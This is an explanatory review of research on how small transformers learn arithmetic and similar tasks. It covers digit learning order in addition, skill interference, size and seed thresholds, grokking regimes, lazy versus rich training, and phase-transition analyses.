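Linking all the rows and columns of an n-by-n table takes at least 2n − 1 entries. For the numbers 0 to 99, that is 199 out of 10,000, but 199 randomly chosen entries would usually leave some rows or columns unconnected. By a standard estimate, 500 random entries link the whole table only about 30% of the time, while 1,000 do so more than 99% of the time. The chance of being able to complete the table therefore rises steeply, even though each new example adds only one entry.

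Lee and colleagues gave a completion algorithm and a transformer the same random selections of two-digit sums. Both became almost perfect at about 1,500 examples. The theory predicts only that the threshold grows roughly in proportion to n, so the 1,500 comes from running the algorithm. The rule used in the small table above would usually succeed with fewer than 1,000 examples.

Another problem is that the algorithm printed in the paper's appendix fills a gap by setting the determinant of a two-by-two block to zero, which is correct for tables of rank 1 but not for addition. If three entries of a block are 2, 3 and 3, the rule gives 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5 for the fourth, when the right answer is 4. The code that produced the results may differ from the printed version, but until that is clear, the agreement at 1,500 is weak evidence that the transformer learns in a similar way.

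### Numbers left out of training

The transformers could add numbers that never appeared in the training data, which matrix completion can't do because it can't fill in a row with no known entries. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers from the training data, a model trained on reversed sums still got 100% of the sums with those numbers right. Training on detailed worked solutions also led to perfect accuracy with 1,000 examples, although matrix completion needs at least 1,999 known entries to fill in the addition table for the numbers 0 to 999.

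The models can do this because their input is individual digits rather than whole numbers. After 500 numbers are removed, the rest still contain every digit in every place. One could therefore try to defend the account by applying it to the much smaller table of one-digit sums.

Lee and colleagues also removed every number with a 5 in a particular place from the training data, which left an empty row in the small table for that place. The reversed model then correctly answered 66% of sums with a 5 in the units place, 94% with a 5 in the tens place and 85% with a 5 in the hundreds place. Completing a separate table for each place would not explain these results, so the model must have used something it had learned from other places or digits.

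However, the models could not add numbers of new lengths, so the column method they learned seems to be tied to the lengths on which they were trained. A model trained on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit numbers, and a model trained on plain sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit ones. A model trained on detailed solutions for up to three digits copied 8465 as 8, 4, 6 and then added it as a three-digit number.

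These results don't show whether the jump in the reversed format is a change of strategy. A model trained on 1,000 examples might memorise sums, and one trained on 4,000 might add columns. Or both might add columns, but the first might get many of the 200 cases wrong. Accuracy could jump suddenly even if the model were only getting better at one strategy, because an answer counts as right only if every digit is right.

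Repeating the test with wrong digits on models trained with slightly too few examples would help show whether the jump completes a strategy they already use. If their third digit also stays within one of the right value, they are already adding column by column.

### Highest digits first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of the same size on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and measured the error in each digit during training. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. The order was the same when the answers were reversed, even though the units digit is the easiest to compute and is then written first. It was also the same for other arrangements of the digits and for sums of two numbers.

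So the model starts with a rough estimate and refines it. Once the thousands and hundreds digits are right, the answer is less than 100 away from the correct total. In a separate experiment with reversed sums of two numbers, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also found an abrupt jump in training. There, the partial solution was the highest digit, which is just the final carry.

Zhao and colleagues' plain model learned faster than their reversed one. The apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues' results may come from what each study measured. Lee and colleagues counted how many different examples a model needs, while Zhao and colleagues had plenty of examples and counted training steps. The studies also differed in the number of addends, the sampling of examples and the use of markers. Training models on the same sums in both formats, while varying only the number of examples,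 would show whether the reversed format loses its advantage when data is plentiful.

To explain the order, Zhao and colleagues looked at how much information each input digit gives about each output digit. If one of the four numbers ends in 8 and the others are random, the total is equally likely to end in any digit, so a single input digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer. Similarly, knowing only some of the bits gives no information about their parity. The thousands digit is easier, because a high hundreds digit in one number makes a large total more likely.

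Information about the carries makes the other digits easier to learn. For example, if a column contains an 8 and produces no carry, its output digit can only be 8 or 9. A model that has learned something about the carries from the higher digits can therefore find patterns in the lower ones. Zhao and colleagues proved that these relationships exist in the data and found that the loss dropped sharply whenever the model's predictions began to match one of them.

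They then tested whether learning the lower digits depends on the higher ones by replacing the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. In the reversed format, the model learned none of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have disrupted training in general, so they also trained a model on correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. Errors in the other three digits stayed near 90%, the same as guessing.

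This is strong evidence that learning the highest digit helps the model learn the rest, even though column addition doesn't use the highest digit to compute the others. But the model doesn't have to learn each digit before it can learn the next lower one, because it still learned the units digit when the tens digit was random.

Here, the jump in whole-answer accuracy looks more like the model completing a strategy than replacing it. A model that has learned the first three digits and guesses the units gets the whole answer right 10% of the time, so most of the improvement comes when it learns the last digit. But the finished model might instead have replaced its estimate with a separate method for exact sums. Researchers could test this by locating and removing the parts of the network that compute the higher digits. If the units digit stays correct, the model has a separate method for it.

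The order in which models learn the digits of an answer depends on the task. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models learned the answer from both ends inward. The units digit of a product depends on only one pair of input digits, so it is easy to learn early. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a similar order for products of two four-digit numbers, with the middle digits learned last. Those digits depend on up to four pairs of input digits and on large carries. The model learned them in a spaced format but never in a compact one. An intermediate score in this experiment meant that the model had learned some positions well and was still failing on others.

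### Skills that interfere with each other

Zhao and colleagues use the term "shattered compositionality" for learning the parts of a task all at once or in a different order from the usual human procedure, especially when the parts then interfere with each other. For example, a model trained to compare two four-digit numbers soon learned to compare the thousands digits. After about 200 steps it began to learn that identical digits mean "equal", and it got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the first digit. After about 500 steps it was combining the two rules correctly.

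In this case, the model temporarily changed how it answered some questions. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose without revealing the conflict, so the researchers had to use pairs that differed in a single digit to find it.

A similar problem appeared when models sorted lists of three-digit and four-digit numbers. Early in training, they often compared first digits and ignored length. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, a model would start its answer with 2, as if 2774 were the smallest. These errors peaked at nearly 80% on lists designed to provoke them and later declined.

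Other errors remained at the end of training. Given 6589 and 6682, a model sometimes wrote 6582 and 6689, which mix digits from both. The total error rate on ordinary lists was 1.7%, but mixing errors alone reached 6.6% on lists where sorting by the hundreds digits and sorting by the units digits would give opposite orders. The rate of mixing errors was 3.6% when both digits gave the same order, and zero in a test where the tens digits of the two numbers differed. This suggests that the model loses track of which number it is copying when both contain the same digit in the same place.

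The choice of training examples can hide such weaknesses. One model trained on numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9,999 sorted similar lists perfectly. But about 90% of those numbers have four digits, so its training data included few shorter numbers. On lists with one number of each length from one to four digits, its accuracy stayed below 10%.

Zhao and colleagues report a related weakness in large language models. They inserted up to six more amounts into 50 school word problems that involve adding several amounts. Accuracy fell in all ten models tested, and the mistakes included leaving out an amount or counting one twice. The decline alone is weak evidence of interference between skills, because even a model that uses the same method throughout has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem.

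## Model size and random seed: thresholds that move with the task and the run

Most of the experiments so far kept the network's size fixed and changed its training. In those that varied size, wide networks could both learn a rule and memorize the wrong labels in the training data. Wider models also needed a higher attention rate to look like Clock, and a five-layer model began to ignore its written steps sooner than a three-layer one. Size can also determine whether a model learns a task at all. Researchers often report the smallest successful size as a threshold, but that size changes with the other tasks in training, the amount of data and the seed.

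### How large a model each operation needs

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), from IBM Research, looks for the smallest transformers that can learn a few simple operations. It uses ListOps, a dataset of nested expressions such as

max(2, sum(7, 8, 9), median(1, 6, 3)).

Sums are taken modulo 10, so the inner sum of 24 becomes 4. The median of 1, 3 and 6 is 3. The answer is the largest of 2, 4 and 3, which is 4.

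Sum modulo 10 needed larger models than any other single operation. One likely reason is that a single unknown digit leaves the answer completely open, as it does with parity. By contrast, a list that contains a 9 has a maximum of 9 whatever the other digits are.

One version of the paper, titled *The Role of Task Complexity in Emergent Abilities of Small Language Models*, relates the required size to the complexity of the task. In theory, a task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that performs it. No general procedure can find that program, so the researchers used a rough substitute based on code length. They report that the number of weights a model needs, N, follows a power law in this length C:

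N ∝ Cᵏ, with k close to 3.

Doubling the length of the code would then require almost eight times as many weights.

Code length is a loose measure because it depends on what the programming language already provides. In Python, "max(x)" is five characters shorter than "sum(x) % 10". Code that finds the median by sorting the list is longer than either, although sum needed the larger model.

### Sum becomes easier alongside max and median

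Models trained on max, median and sum together learned sum earlier in training, and at smaller sizes, than models trained on sum alone. This is hard to reconcile with a law based on code length. A program that can do all three operations can also do sum, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for sum. If complexity alone set the required size, adding two operations would not reduce it.

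The embeddings suggest that the two kinds of training lead to different methods. The digit vectors showed no sign of numerical structure in models trained only on sum, but in the jointly trained models they had a number-like arrangement and clearly separated odd digits from even ones. This separation helps with sums because knowing which digits are odd is enough to tell whether the total is odd, which rules out five of the ten possible answers. The sum-only models also relied more on their feed-forward layers, while the jointly trained ones relied more on attention.

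*Small Models, Smarter Learning* suggests that the sum-only models may be memorising. Ten digits make only 100 pairs to add, and a model that had stored them all could add a long list by looking up one pair after another. It would get new expressions right, unlike the memorising solutions in modular addition, but it would treat the digits as ten arbitrary symbols. Max and median depend on the order of the digits, so training on them pushes a model to learn, for example, that 7 comes between 6 and 8.

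The embeddings alone don't prove that the jointly trained models add differently. Those models need the numerical order of the digits to compute max and median, so the order would appear in their embeddings even if they still looked up sums in a table. An intervention that disturbed the order but kept the digits distinct would show whether the sums depend on the order.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the operations help each other. Models too small to learn sum from scratch could learn it after training on max and median, though some of the benefit may come from learning to read nested brackets, which those tasks also teach. The size threshold for learning sum from scratch was therefore higher than the smallest size that can do the task, because training from random weights failed to find solutions that fit in smaller models.

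### Hundreds of runs at each size

Models of the same size with the same training data can also end up with very different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied sums of four numbers, measured how often this happens. They trained transformers from scratch with hundreds of seeds, varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

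The main task was addition, with the answer written in reverse order and markers to help the model match up the digits. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. On a second task, counting, they were trained on lengths up to 30 and tested at length 60.

At many sizes, the scores on longer sums formed two clusters, one high and one low, with few models in between. A researcher who trains only one model per size gets a score from one cluster or the other. The curve of score against size jumps if consecutive sizes happen to land in different clusters, but can rise smoothly if they land in the same one. On the counting task, one seed produced an abrupt jump and another an almost straight line, although the data and training settings were the same.

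An example with invented odds shows how misleading a single curve can be. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over four sizes:

| Model size (weights) | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 million | 35% | 34.8% | 5% |
| 4 million | 65% | 60.3% | 90% |
| 8 million | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

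The average score rises gradually, while the most common score jumps between 2 and 4 million weights. If many research teams each trained one model per size, about 71% of them would see a single jump from 5% to 90%, but they would disagree about where it happens. About 34% of all teams would find it at 4 million weights, 18% at 2 million and 18% at 8 million. A quarter of the teams would see the ability appear and then vanish at a larger size. The remaining 4% would see no change.

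At the smallest size in this example, a few extra runs aren't enough. There is a 73% chance that three runs would all fail, and a team would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

In the real experiments, Zhao and colleagues found the same difference between the average and the most common score. As models got larger, the most common score on addition rose sharply at one size. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

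On the counting task, average performance across all runs fell over some ranges of model size as models got larger. The larger models in those ranges succeeded less often, but their successful runs were, on average, at least as good as those of the smaller models.

### Whether the two clusters come from the scoring

Accuracy here requires every digit of a 40-digit sum to be right, so the clusters might come from the strict scoring. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second measure based on the loss. For each test sum, they took the largest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over the test set:

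error = average over sums of max(loss on each token).

This measure has no cut-off, so if the loss on every token changes smoothly, the error does too. The runs still formed two clusters, most clearly when successes and failures were about equally common, so the strict scoring can't be the whole explanation.

Successful and failed models plausibly use different strategies, because all the single-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly and failed on longer ones, much as the one-layer sorting method did. But the clusters do not show this, because Zhao and colleagues classified the models by their scores and did not compare their internal methods in this experiment. Removing parts of models from both clusters, as in the sorting study, would test it.

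### A sudden change in what is possible

The odds rose gradually with size except at two points. When the number of layers went from two to three, the distribution of scores changed abruptly, and highly successful runs appeared for the first time. The same happened when the number of heads per layer reached two. Zhao and colleagues located these changes by measuring the distance between the distribution of scores at each size and the distribution at the largest size. This distance fell sharply at both points.

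They call this the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single run at each size would probably have overestimated it. Widening the network did not substitute for depth, since single-layer models failed on longer sums at every width.

The term "minimum capacity" slightly overstates what the experiments can show. They found the smallest size at which this kind of training succeeds often enough to detect. If 300 runs at some size all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. The ListOps transfer test also shows that a network may be able to represent a solution it never learns when trained from random weights.

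### The same pattern in language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs by modifying existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on different mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. For each mix, they used 80 sets of random starting weights.

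With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. With 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The losses at 10% also formed two clusters, and a statistical test found that a single cluster was very unlikely to produce this split by chance (p < 0.001).

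The jump from 0% to 25% mostly reflects answer format, because models in the high cluster produced valid multiple-choice answers and those in the low cluster did not. Only scores above 25% suggest that a model had also recovered some knowledge. So the ability that appeared at random was narrow, even though the test covers many subjects.

The larger model scored around 25% or higher in all its runs with 10% MMLU questions, so greater size seems to make success more reliable. But some of the larger model's advantage may come from longer training, since it made five passes through the data and the smaller model made only two. Fully independent runs might also vary more, because all of these runs shared the same pretrained lower layers.

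*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* offers a reason for this dependence on the seed. It links new abilities in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, to particular attention patterns that form abruptly during training. If an ability needs such a pattern, the starting weights can strongly affect whether a model learns the pattern. The paper describes its Pythia results as purely observational and turns to synthetic tasks to control how hard the pattern is to learn.

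### Trading size for data

The amount of training data also changes the size a model needs. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) mapped this for modular addition with p = 113. The researchers used one-layer transformers with four attention heads and varied the width, which is the length of the model's internal vectors. They averaged results over 11 seeds for each combination of width and dataset size.

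Models of width 64 answered nearly all the unseen questions correctly after training on 3,000 examples, or 23% of the addition table. Models of width 32 needed 4,000 examples, or 31%. Wider models have a smaller critical dataset size, in the terms of Varma's efficiency argument.

Wider models can also memorise more. Huang and colleagues measured this by giving all 12,769 pairs random answers and counting how many a model could reproduce. They gave a + b and b + a the same random answer, so models could use the symmetry just as they can with real sums.

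On a chart of dataset size against width, the amount a model can memorise is a rising curve and the critical dataset size a falling one. The two curves cross, which divides the chart into zones:

| Zone | Size of the training set | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | more than it can memorise | memorises part, then learns some of the rule | width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | within its memory, below the critical size | only memorises | width 32, 2,600 examples |
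| Semi-grokking | close to the critical size | ends with middling test accuracy | width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | within its memory, above the critical size | memorises everything, then learns the rule | width 64, 3,000 examples |

Here, "ungrokking" means that a model never learns the rule, whereas Varma and colleagues used the term for models that lose a rule they have already learned.

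Progression and grokking both lead to late improvement on unseen questions, but for different reasons. A model of width 8 can't store 3,000 answers, so it can lower its training loss further only by learning part of the rule, and its weights grow as it does so. A model of width 64 has already stored the answers and switches to using the rule as its weights shrink. Progression also depended on the seed, appearing in only some of five runs at width 8.

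Averages over 11 seeds don't show how common semi-grokking is, because an average test accuracy of 60% could mean that every run reached about 60%, or that some runs reached 100% and the others close to 0%. Huang and colleagues show an individual run with middling accuracy, and Varma and colleagues found several, so partial generalisation does occur. But Zhao's results suggest that some of the smooth curves on this map could be averages of runs that generalised either almost fully or barely at all.

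### When a larger model does worse

The map explains why a wider model can do worse even when all the training answers are correct. If the dataset is small enough, widening the network takes it from progression to ungrokking, then semi-grokking, then grokking. Test accuracy rises, falls once the model can memorise everything, and rises again when the rule becomes the more efficient solution. With more data than at the crossing point, the model never enters the ungrokking zone, and its accuracy should keep improving with width.

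The experiments on modular addition agreed with this, since the dip appeared with smaller training sets. Huang and colleagues then made a further prediction. If the rule were harder to learn, the critical dataset size would rise and the dip would be deeper. They changed the task to

(a + b)² modulo 113,

and with 3,000 examples the dip did become more pronounced. The new task also has only 57 possible answers instead of 113, however, which could make each answer easier to memorise. Both curves may therefore have moved, so the result supports the map but doesn't show which change deepened the dip.

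When a model had to learn modular addition alongside a task it could only memorise, its accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times as large as one that learned addition alone. The ability to solve unseen sums appeared sooner when Huang and colleagues kept memorisation and generalisation in separate parts of the network's weights.

This is the opposite of the ListOps result, where extra tasks reduced the size a model needed. Max, median and sum can share a representation of numbers, so learning one can help with another, whereas unrelated facts have no shared structure and use up capacity that the rule needs.

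The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a later experiment by a different team, using OLMo language models of between 4 million and 4 billion weights. The team mixed rare tasks into the training data, and only the larger models learned them reliably. The team attributes this to small networks using their limited capacity for frequent or important tasks, so that common tasks crowd out rare ones. This supports Huang's account of competition for capacity, but the experiment doesn't test the boundaries between the zones.

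Making a model wider can lower or raise the amount of training data it needs to learn a rule. Huang's wider models needed fewer examples to learn addition, although they could also memorise more. Park's wider models needed more training chains before they switched from recall to inference.

### What a size threshold can mean

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) notes that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". Simpler training data, for example, can lower that scale. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million weights on simplified text. The models got better at doing tasks without examples or further training, an ability usually associated with models that have billions of weights.

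A claim that an ability appears at 10 million weights could mean that no smaller network can represent a solution, that training never finds one in smaller networks, or that it usually doesn't. None of these experiments shows the first, and in the ListOps transfer test a network below the apparent threshold could represent a solution. In Zhao's addition experiments, the smallest size at which training ever found a solution was far enough below the size at which it usually did that someone running each size once could easily have confused the two.

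It would be more useful to report how often models succeed under a particular kind of training. For Zhao's addition task, that means the share of three-layer, eight-head models that score above 20% on 40-digit sums after training on sums of up to 35 digits. Anyone who changed the data or trained for longer would then know which number to measure again.

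## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in what the experimenters varied, how they identified a strategy and whether the networks had attention. In the table, "both" means that a change appeared within single training runs and between finished models.

| Condition varied | Competing strategies | How researchers identified them | Does accuracy reveal the change? | Where the change appears | Attention |
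|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | memorising or rotation | frequency analysis and ablation | yes, on unseen questions | both | yes, but not in some later theory |
| Label noise | learning the rule, the errors or both | removing groups of hidden units | yes, from training and test accuracy together | both | no in the main results |
| Attention rate and width | Clock or Pizza | gradients and logits | no | across conditions, gradually | from none to full |
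| Noise in the written steps | stepwise or skip-step | altering the written step | only partly | both | yes |
| Share of worked solutions | answering at once or writing the steps | reading the output | yes, with greedy decoding | across conditions and during reinforcement learning | yes |
| Number of tasks | recalling or inferring | new tasks and comparison with exact formulas | mainly on new tasks | both | yes |
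| Format and number of examples in addition | adding by columns or a less regular method | inserting wrong digits | accuracy jumps, but the strategy may not change | both, for accuracy | yes |
| Model size and seed | depends on the task, e.g. memorising or computing | mostly scores, some embeddings | yes, on longer or unseen inputs | across sizes and seeds | yes |

Accuracy on familiar questions would not show the change from Clock to Pizza at all, and it would miss much of the difference between recalling and inferring. In multi-digit addition, by contrast, accuracy jumps without clear evidence that one strategy has replaced another.

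### Why one strategy replaces another

Most explanations of these changes assume that training could reach several solutions, which differ in how well they fit the data or how large their weights must be. In these explanations, gradient descent tends to find a solution that is simpler or faster to learn first, then moves to another if that lowers the sum of the loss and the weight penalty.

Changing the training conditions shifts this balance. According to the efficiency argument, more data makes memorising less efficient. More errors in the written steps make stepwise reasoning fit the data less well. With more tasks, the model has more to store for recall, and recall takes longer to overtake inference.

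The switch in the parity experiments comes from greedy decoding, so explaining it doesn't require such a competition. Clock and Pizza don't match the pattern well either, since the proposed reason for the boundary between them is not a difference in fit or weight penalty.

Even when one solution is clearly better, training may not reach it. With equal noise in the question and the written step, the three-layer model was still in its mixed mode when training ended. Some modular-addition models stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs. A bias toward one solution can't explain why sorting models split into two groups when only their random seeds differed.

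Simplicity is also hard to measure in advance. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, sums became easier to learn alongside two other operations, which code length can't explain. When the researchers varied the number of operands and the depth of nesting in the combined task, models tended to start succeeding at similar sizes if the two numbers had the same total, as with three operands at depth 5 and five operands at depth 3. This pattern is useful, but the researchers found it by training the models, not by calculating simplicity beforehand.

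The order of the strategies can also differ between tasks. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared the accuracy of models' final answers with the accuracy of their complete written solutions. On comparison and sorting tasks, a temporary gap opened between the two midway through training, which suggests that the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the steps. Wang and colleagues saw the reverse order on noisy arithmetic, where the model followed the step first and skipped it later. A preference for the easier strategy could explain both results, but only if we already know which strategy is easier on each task.

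### Grokking as a first-order phase transition

In a *first-order* transition like boiling, a quantity such as density jumps from one value to another. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies the theory of such transitions to networks without attention. One of its two tasks is modular addition.

Their theory describes each hidden unit by an *order parameter*, Φ, which measures how strongly the unit has picked up a useful feature, such as a wave of one frequency. After long training with random noise in every update, the probability of finding a unit at a given Φ is proportional to

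exp(−d × S(Φ)),

where d is the size of the system, such as the modulus. We can picture S as a landscape in which units settle in the lowest valley. One valley is at Φ = 0, where a unit ignores the feature, and another is at a value where the unit has learned it. More data or less noise lowers the second valley relative to the first. Because the valleys are far apart, a unit has to jump between them.

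The change is more abrupt in larger systems. Suppose the second valley starts 0.01 higher than the first and ends 0.01 lower. If we ignore the widths of the valleys, the share of units in the second valley rises from 27% to 73% when d = 100, and from 0.005% to 99.995% when d = 1,000.

In the theory, however, the units don't all switch together. As some of them learn the feature, the network's error falls, which weakens the pressure on the others to learn it. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing steam, where droplets form and relieve the pressure until all the steam has condensed. For addition modulo 401, they calculated that this mixed phase, in which only some units have learned the feature, begins when the variance of the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The network's error starts to fall at the start of this phase and drops gradually by 30% over its course,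 even though each unit switches abruptly.

The theory assumes very large networks trained until the distribution of their weights stops changing. It therefore describes transitions that occur as conditions vary, not as training proceeds, so it can't explain the delay in grokking. "Noise" in the theory means random variation in the updates, not wrong labels.

The modular-addition calculation also assumes training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen questions. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, but report that the same feature learning occurs with finite datasets. They added a weight penalty to make the equations solvable, and say that a more natural penalty gave similar results.

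Rubin and colleagues got their modular-addition results by solving equations. For their other task, learning a cubic function, they trained ensembles of 200 networks at several scales. As the theory predicts, the transition became sharper when they enlarged the network, the input and the dataset together.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that does involve training time. In *lazy* training, a network fits its data while its internal features barely change. If w₀ stands for the starting weights, the network's output for an input x is then close to

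f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) shows how the output responds to each weight at the start of training. In *lazy* training, it acts as a fixed set of features, and the network only learns a combination of them that fits the answers. In *rich* training, the features change too. Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a network first fits its training set lazily and only later learns features that work on new inputs.

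Multiplying the network's output by a number, α, controls how much its features change during training. In a made-up example, a network has one weight, w, which starts at 1, and its output is α(w² − 1). To output 1, the weight has to rise to 1.41 when α = 1, but only to 1.005 when α = 100. The gradient of the output with respect to w, 2αw, acts as the network's feature, and it changes by 41% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. With a large α, the network can therefore fit the answer with almost the same feature it started with.

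A delay also requires starting features that suit the task badly, because otherwise the lazy solution would already work on new inputs. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss falls together with training loss. For one quadratic task with D input numbers, the number of examples needed to generalise grows as D² with fixed features but only as D with learned features. Grokking is possible between these two amounts.

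Kumar and colleagues then varied α in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. The delay changed continuously with α and had practically disappeared at α = 0.15. This evidence is useful because the network had attention and the experiment changed the supposed cause directly. It also suggests that the long delay results from how training starts and is not a fixed property of the task.

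The account also covers runs that the efficiency argument doesn't explain. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It generalised late while its weights were growing. Earlier studies had linked grokking to large starting weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that this link arises because large starting weights make a network lazier, and that rescaling the output has the same effect.

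Later papers partly agree. *Position* (2025), which recommends studying simplified linear models first, attributes grokking to poor initialisation and lists other ways to remove the delay, such as enlarging the target values. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also adopts the lazy-to-rich description but describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

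Kumar and colleagues don't predict how much data or time a network needs before it generalises. They suggest that weight decay may help by pushing a network out of the lazy regime, and they acknowledge that the role of adaptive optimisers, which most grokking experiments use, is poorly understood. It is also unclear whether all memorising solutions are lazy. In the network He and colleagues studied, waves grew in the hidden units during memorisation, so its features were already changing.

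### How the starting weights decide what a transformer learns

The size of the starting weights can also determine a model's final strategy. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number. The symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, so 50 followed by the pair (1, 2) gives 56.

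There are 16 ordered pairs of symbols. The training data gave correct answers for 14 of them and used a deliberately wrong rule for (3, 4), which subtracted 6 instead of 10. It left out (4, 3). A model that had learned each operation separately would subtract 10 for (4, 3), while a model that ignored the order of the symbols would copy the exception and subtract 6.

Zhang and colleagues drew each starting weight at random with a standard deviation of

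d^(−γ),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. With 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.1 at γ = 0.5 and 0.01 at γ = 1. Their phase diagram has γ on one axis and the number of layers on the other.

| Starting weights | Answer for 50 followed by (4, 3) | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | four separate operations |
| Large | 44 | ten pairs, ignoring order |
| Very large, in deep models | unreliable | fails even on some of the pairs it trained on |

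The strategies also differ internally. In a two-layer model with large starting weights, the first layer merged the two symbols and the second added information about the number. With small starting weights, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second put the results together. These models also used nearly parallel vectors to represent questions with the same answer, such as 36 followed by (3, 3) and 30 followed by (2, 2), which both give 32. The models that ignored order had no such shared representation, so they had to store more separate connections between questions and answers.

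This agrees with Kumar's account, since small starting weights force a network to change its features. But "memorising" is a slightly misleading name for copying the answer from (3, 4). All the operations are additions or subtractions, so in the rest of the data a pair gives the same answer in either order. The model learned this real pattern and applied it to the one case where the researchers had broken it.

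The phase diagram shows the best results for each setting, not typical ones. For each seed, Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates and took the highest accuracy for each of the two possible answers separately. They then averaged these over only three seeds. A model with the GPT-2 architecture showed a similar trend over four runs.

On more realistic language tasks, models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large starting weights and weak decay. Because the models differed in both settings, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. In one task, both models scored over 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but differed clearly on new ones.

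### Whether the transitions narrow with size

In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In any finite system it is smoother, as in the example with the two valleys. Researchers can still test for one with *finite-size scaling*, in which they repeat the experiment at several sizes and check whether the transition narrows in a predictable way. If its width stays the same at every size, it is an ordinary smooth change, however steep it looks.

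Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, illustrate the method with image classifiers. The two physicists, one of them at the University of Potsdam, added increasing noise to test images and recorded when accuracy collapsed. For eight networks with 5 to 66 million weights, the collapse was centred on the same noise level and was steeper in larger networks. In smaller networks, trained separately, they measured the width of the transition over a thousandfold range of sizes and found

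width ∝ N^(−0.27),

where N is the number of weights. A network ten times larger therefore has a transition about 46% narrower.

Seidler and Abel tested only one family of networks. More importantly, they added the noise after training, so each network kept the same weights and strategy while its accuracy collapsed. A transition can therefore pass this kind of test even if the network's strategy does not change.

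Of the eight cases, the one on the amount of training data has the clearest test of this kind. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and treated the modulus p as the system size. They used 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten data fractions and 50 seeds for each combination. A second experiment used six primes up to 397 and data fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 in steps of 0.01.

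They measured the model's internal representations instead of its accuracy. For unseen questions, they calculated how much the representations vary in each direction, then compared the five strongest directions with the rest:

m = ln(variation in the top five / variation in all others).

m is 2.2 when the top five directions account for 90% of the variation and 4.6 when they account for 99%. A high value means the model's representation lies mostly in a few directions, as one would expect from a method based on a few waves.

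As p increased, the change from low to high m became steeper. Bi and colleagues then calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. This quantity depends on how unevenly m is spread across the seeds but not on its overall scale. At a true transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross near the same data fraction. They did so at about 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, where the crossings also lay closer together.

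The variation between seeds gave a further test. The peak of this variation should level off as the prime p grows if the change is smooth, but keep growing if there is a true transition. A growing curve fitted much better than one that levels off, but Bi and colleagues tried only one simple formula for the smooth case, and their largest prime was less than eight times the smallest.

Longer training might also move the boundary, especially at large p, because late generalisation can take a long time near the critical amount of data. Runs lasted at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At a data fraction of 0.4, a model could see each example about 325 times when p = 397, but well over 10,000 times when p = 53.

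Bi and colleagues can't say whether the transition is first-order, as Rubin's theory would suggest. U became negative at the two largest primes, which is some evidence that it is. But a first-order transition should also divide the seeds into two groups near the boundary, and Bi and colleagues found only one group.

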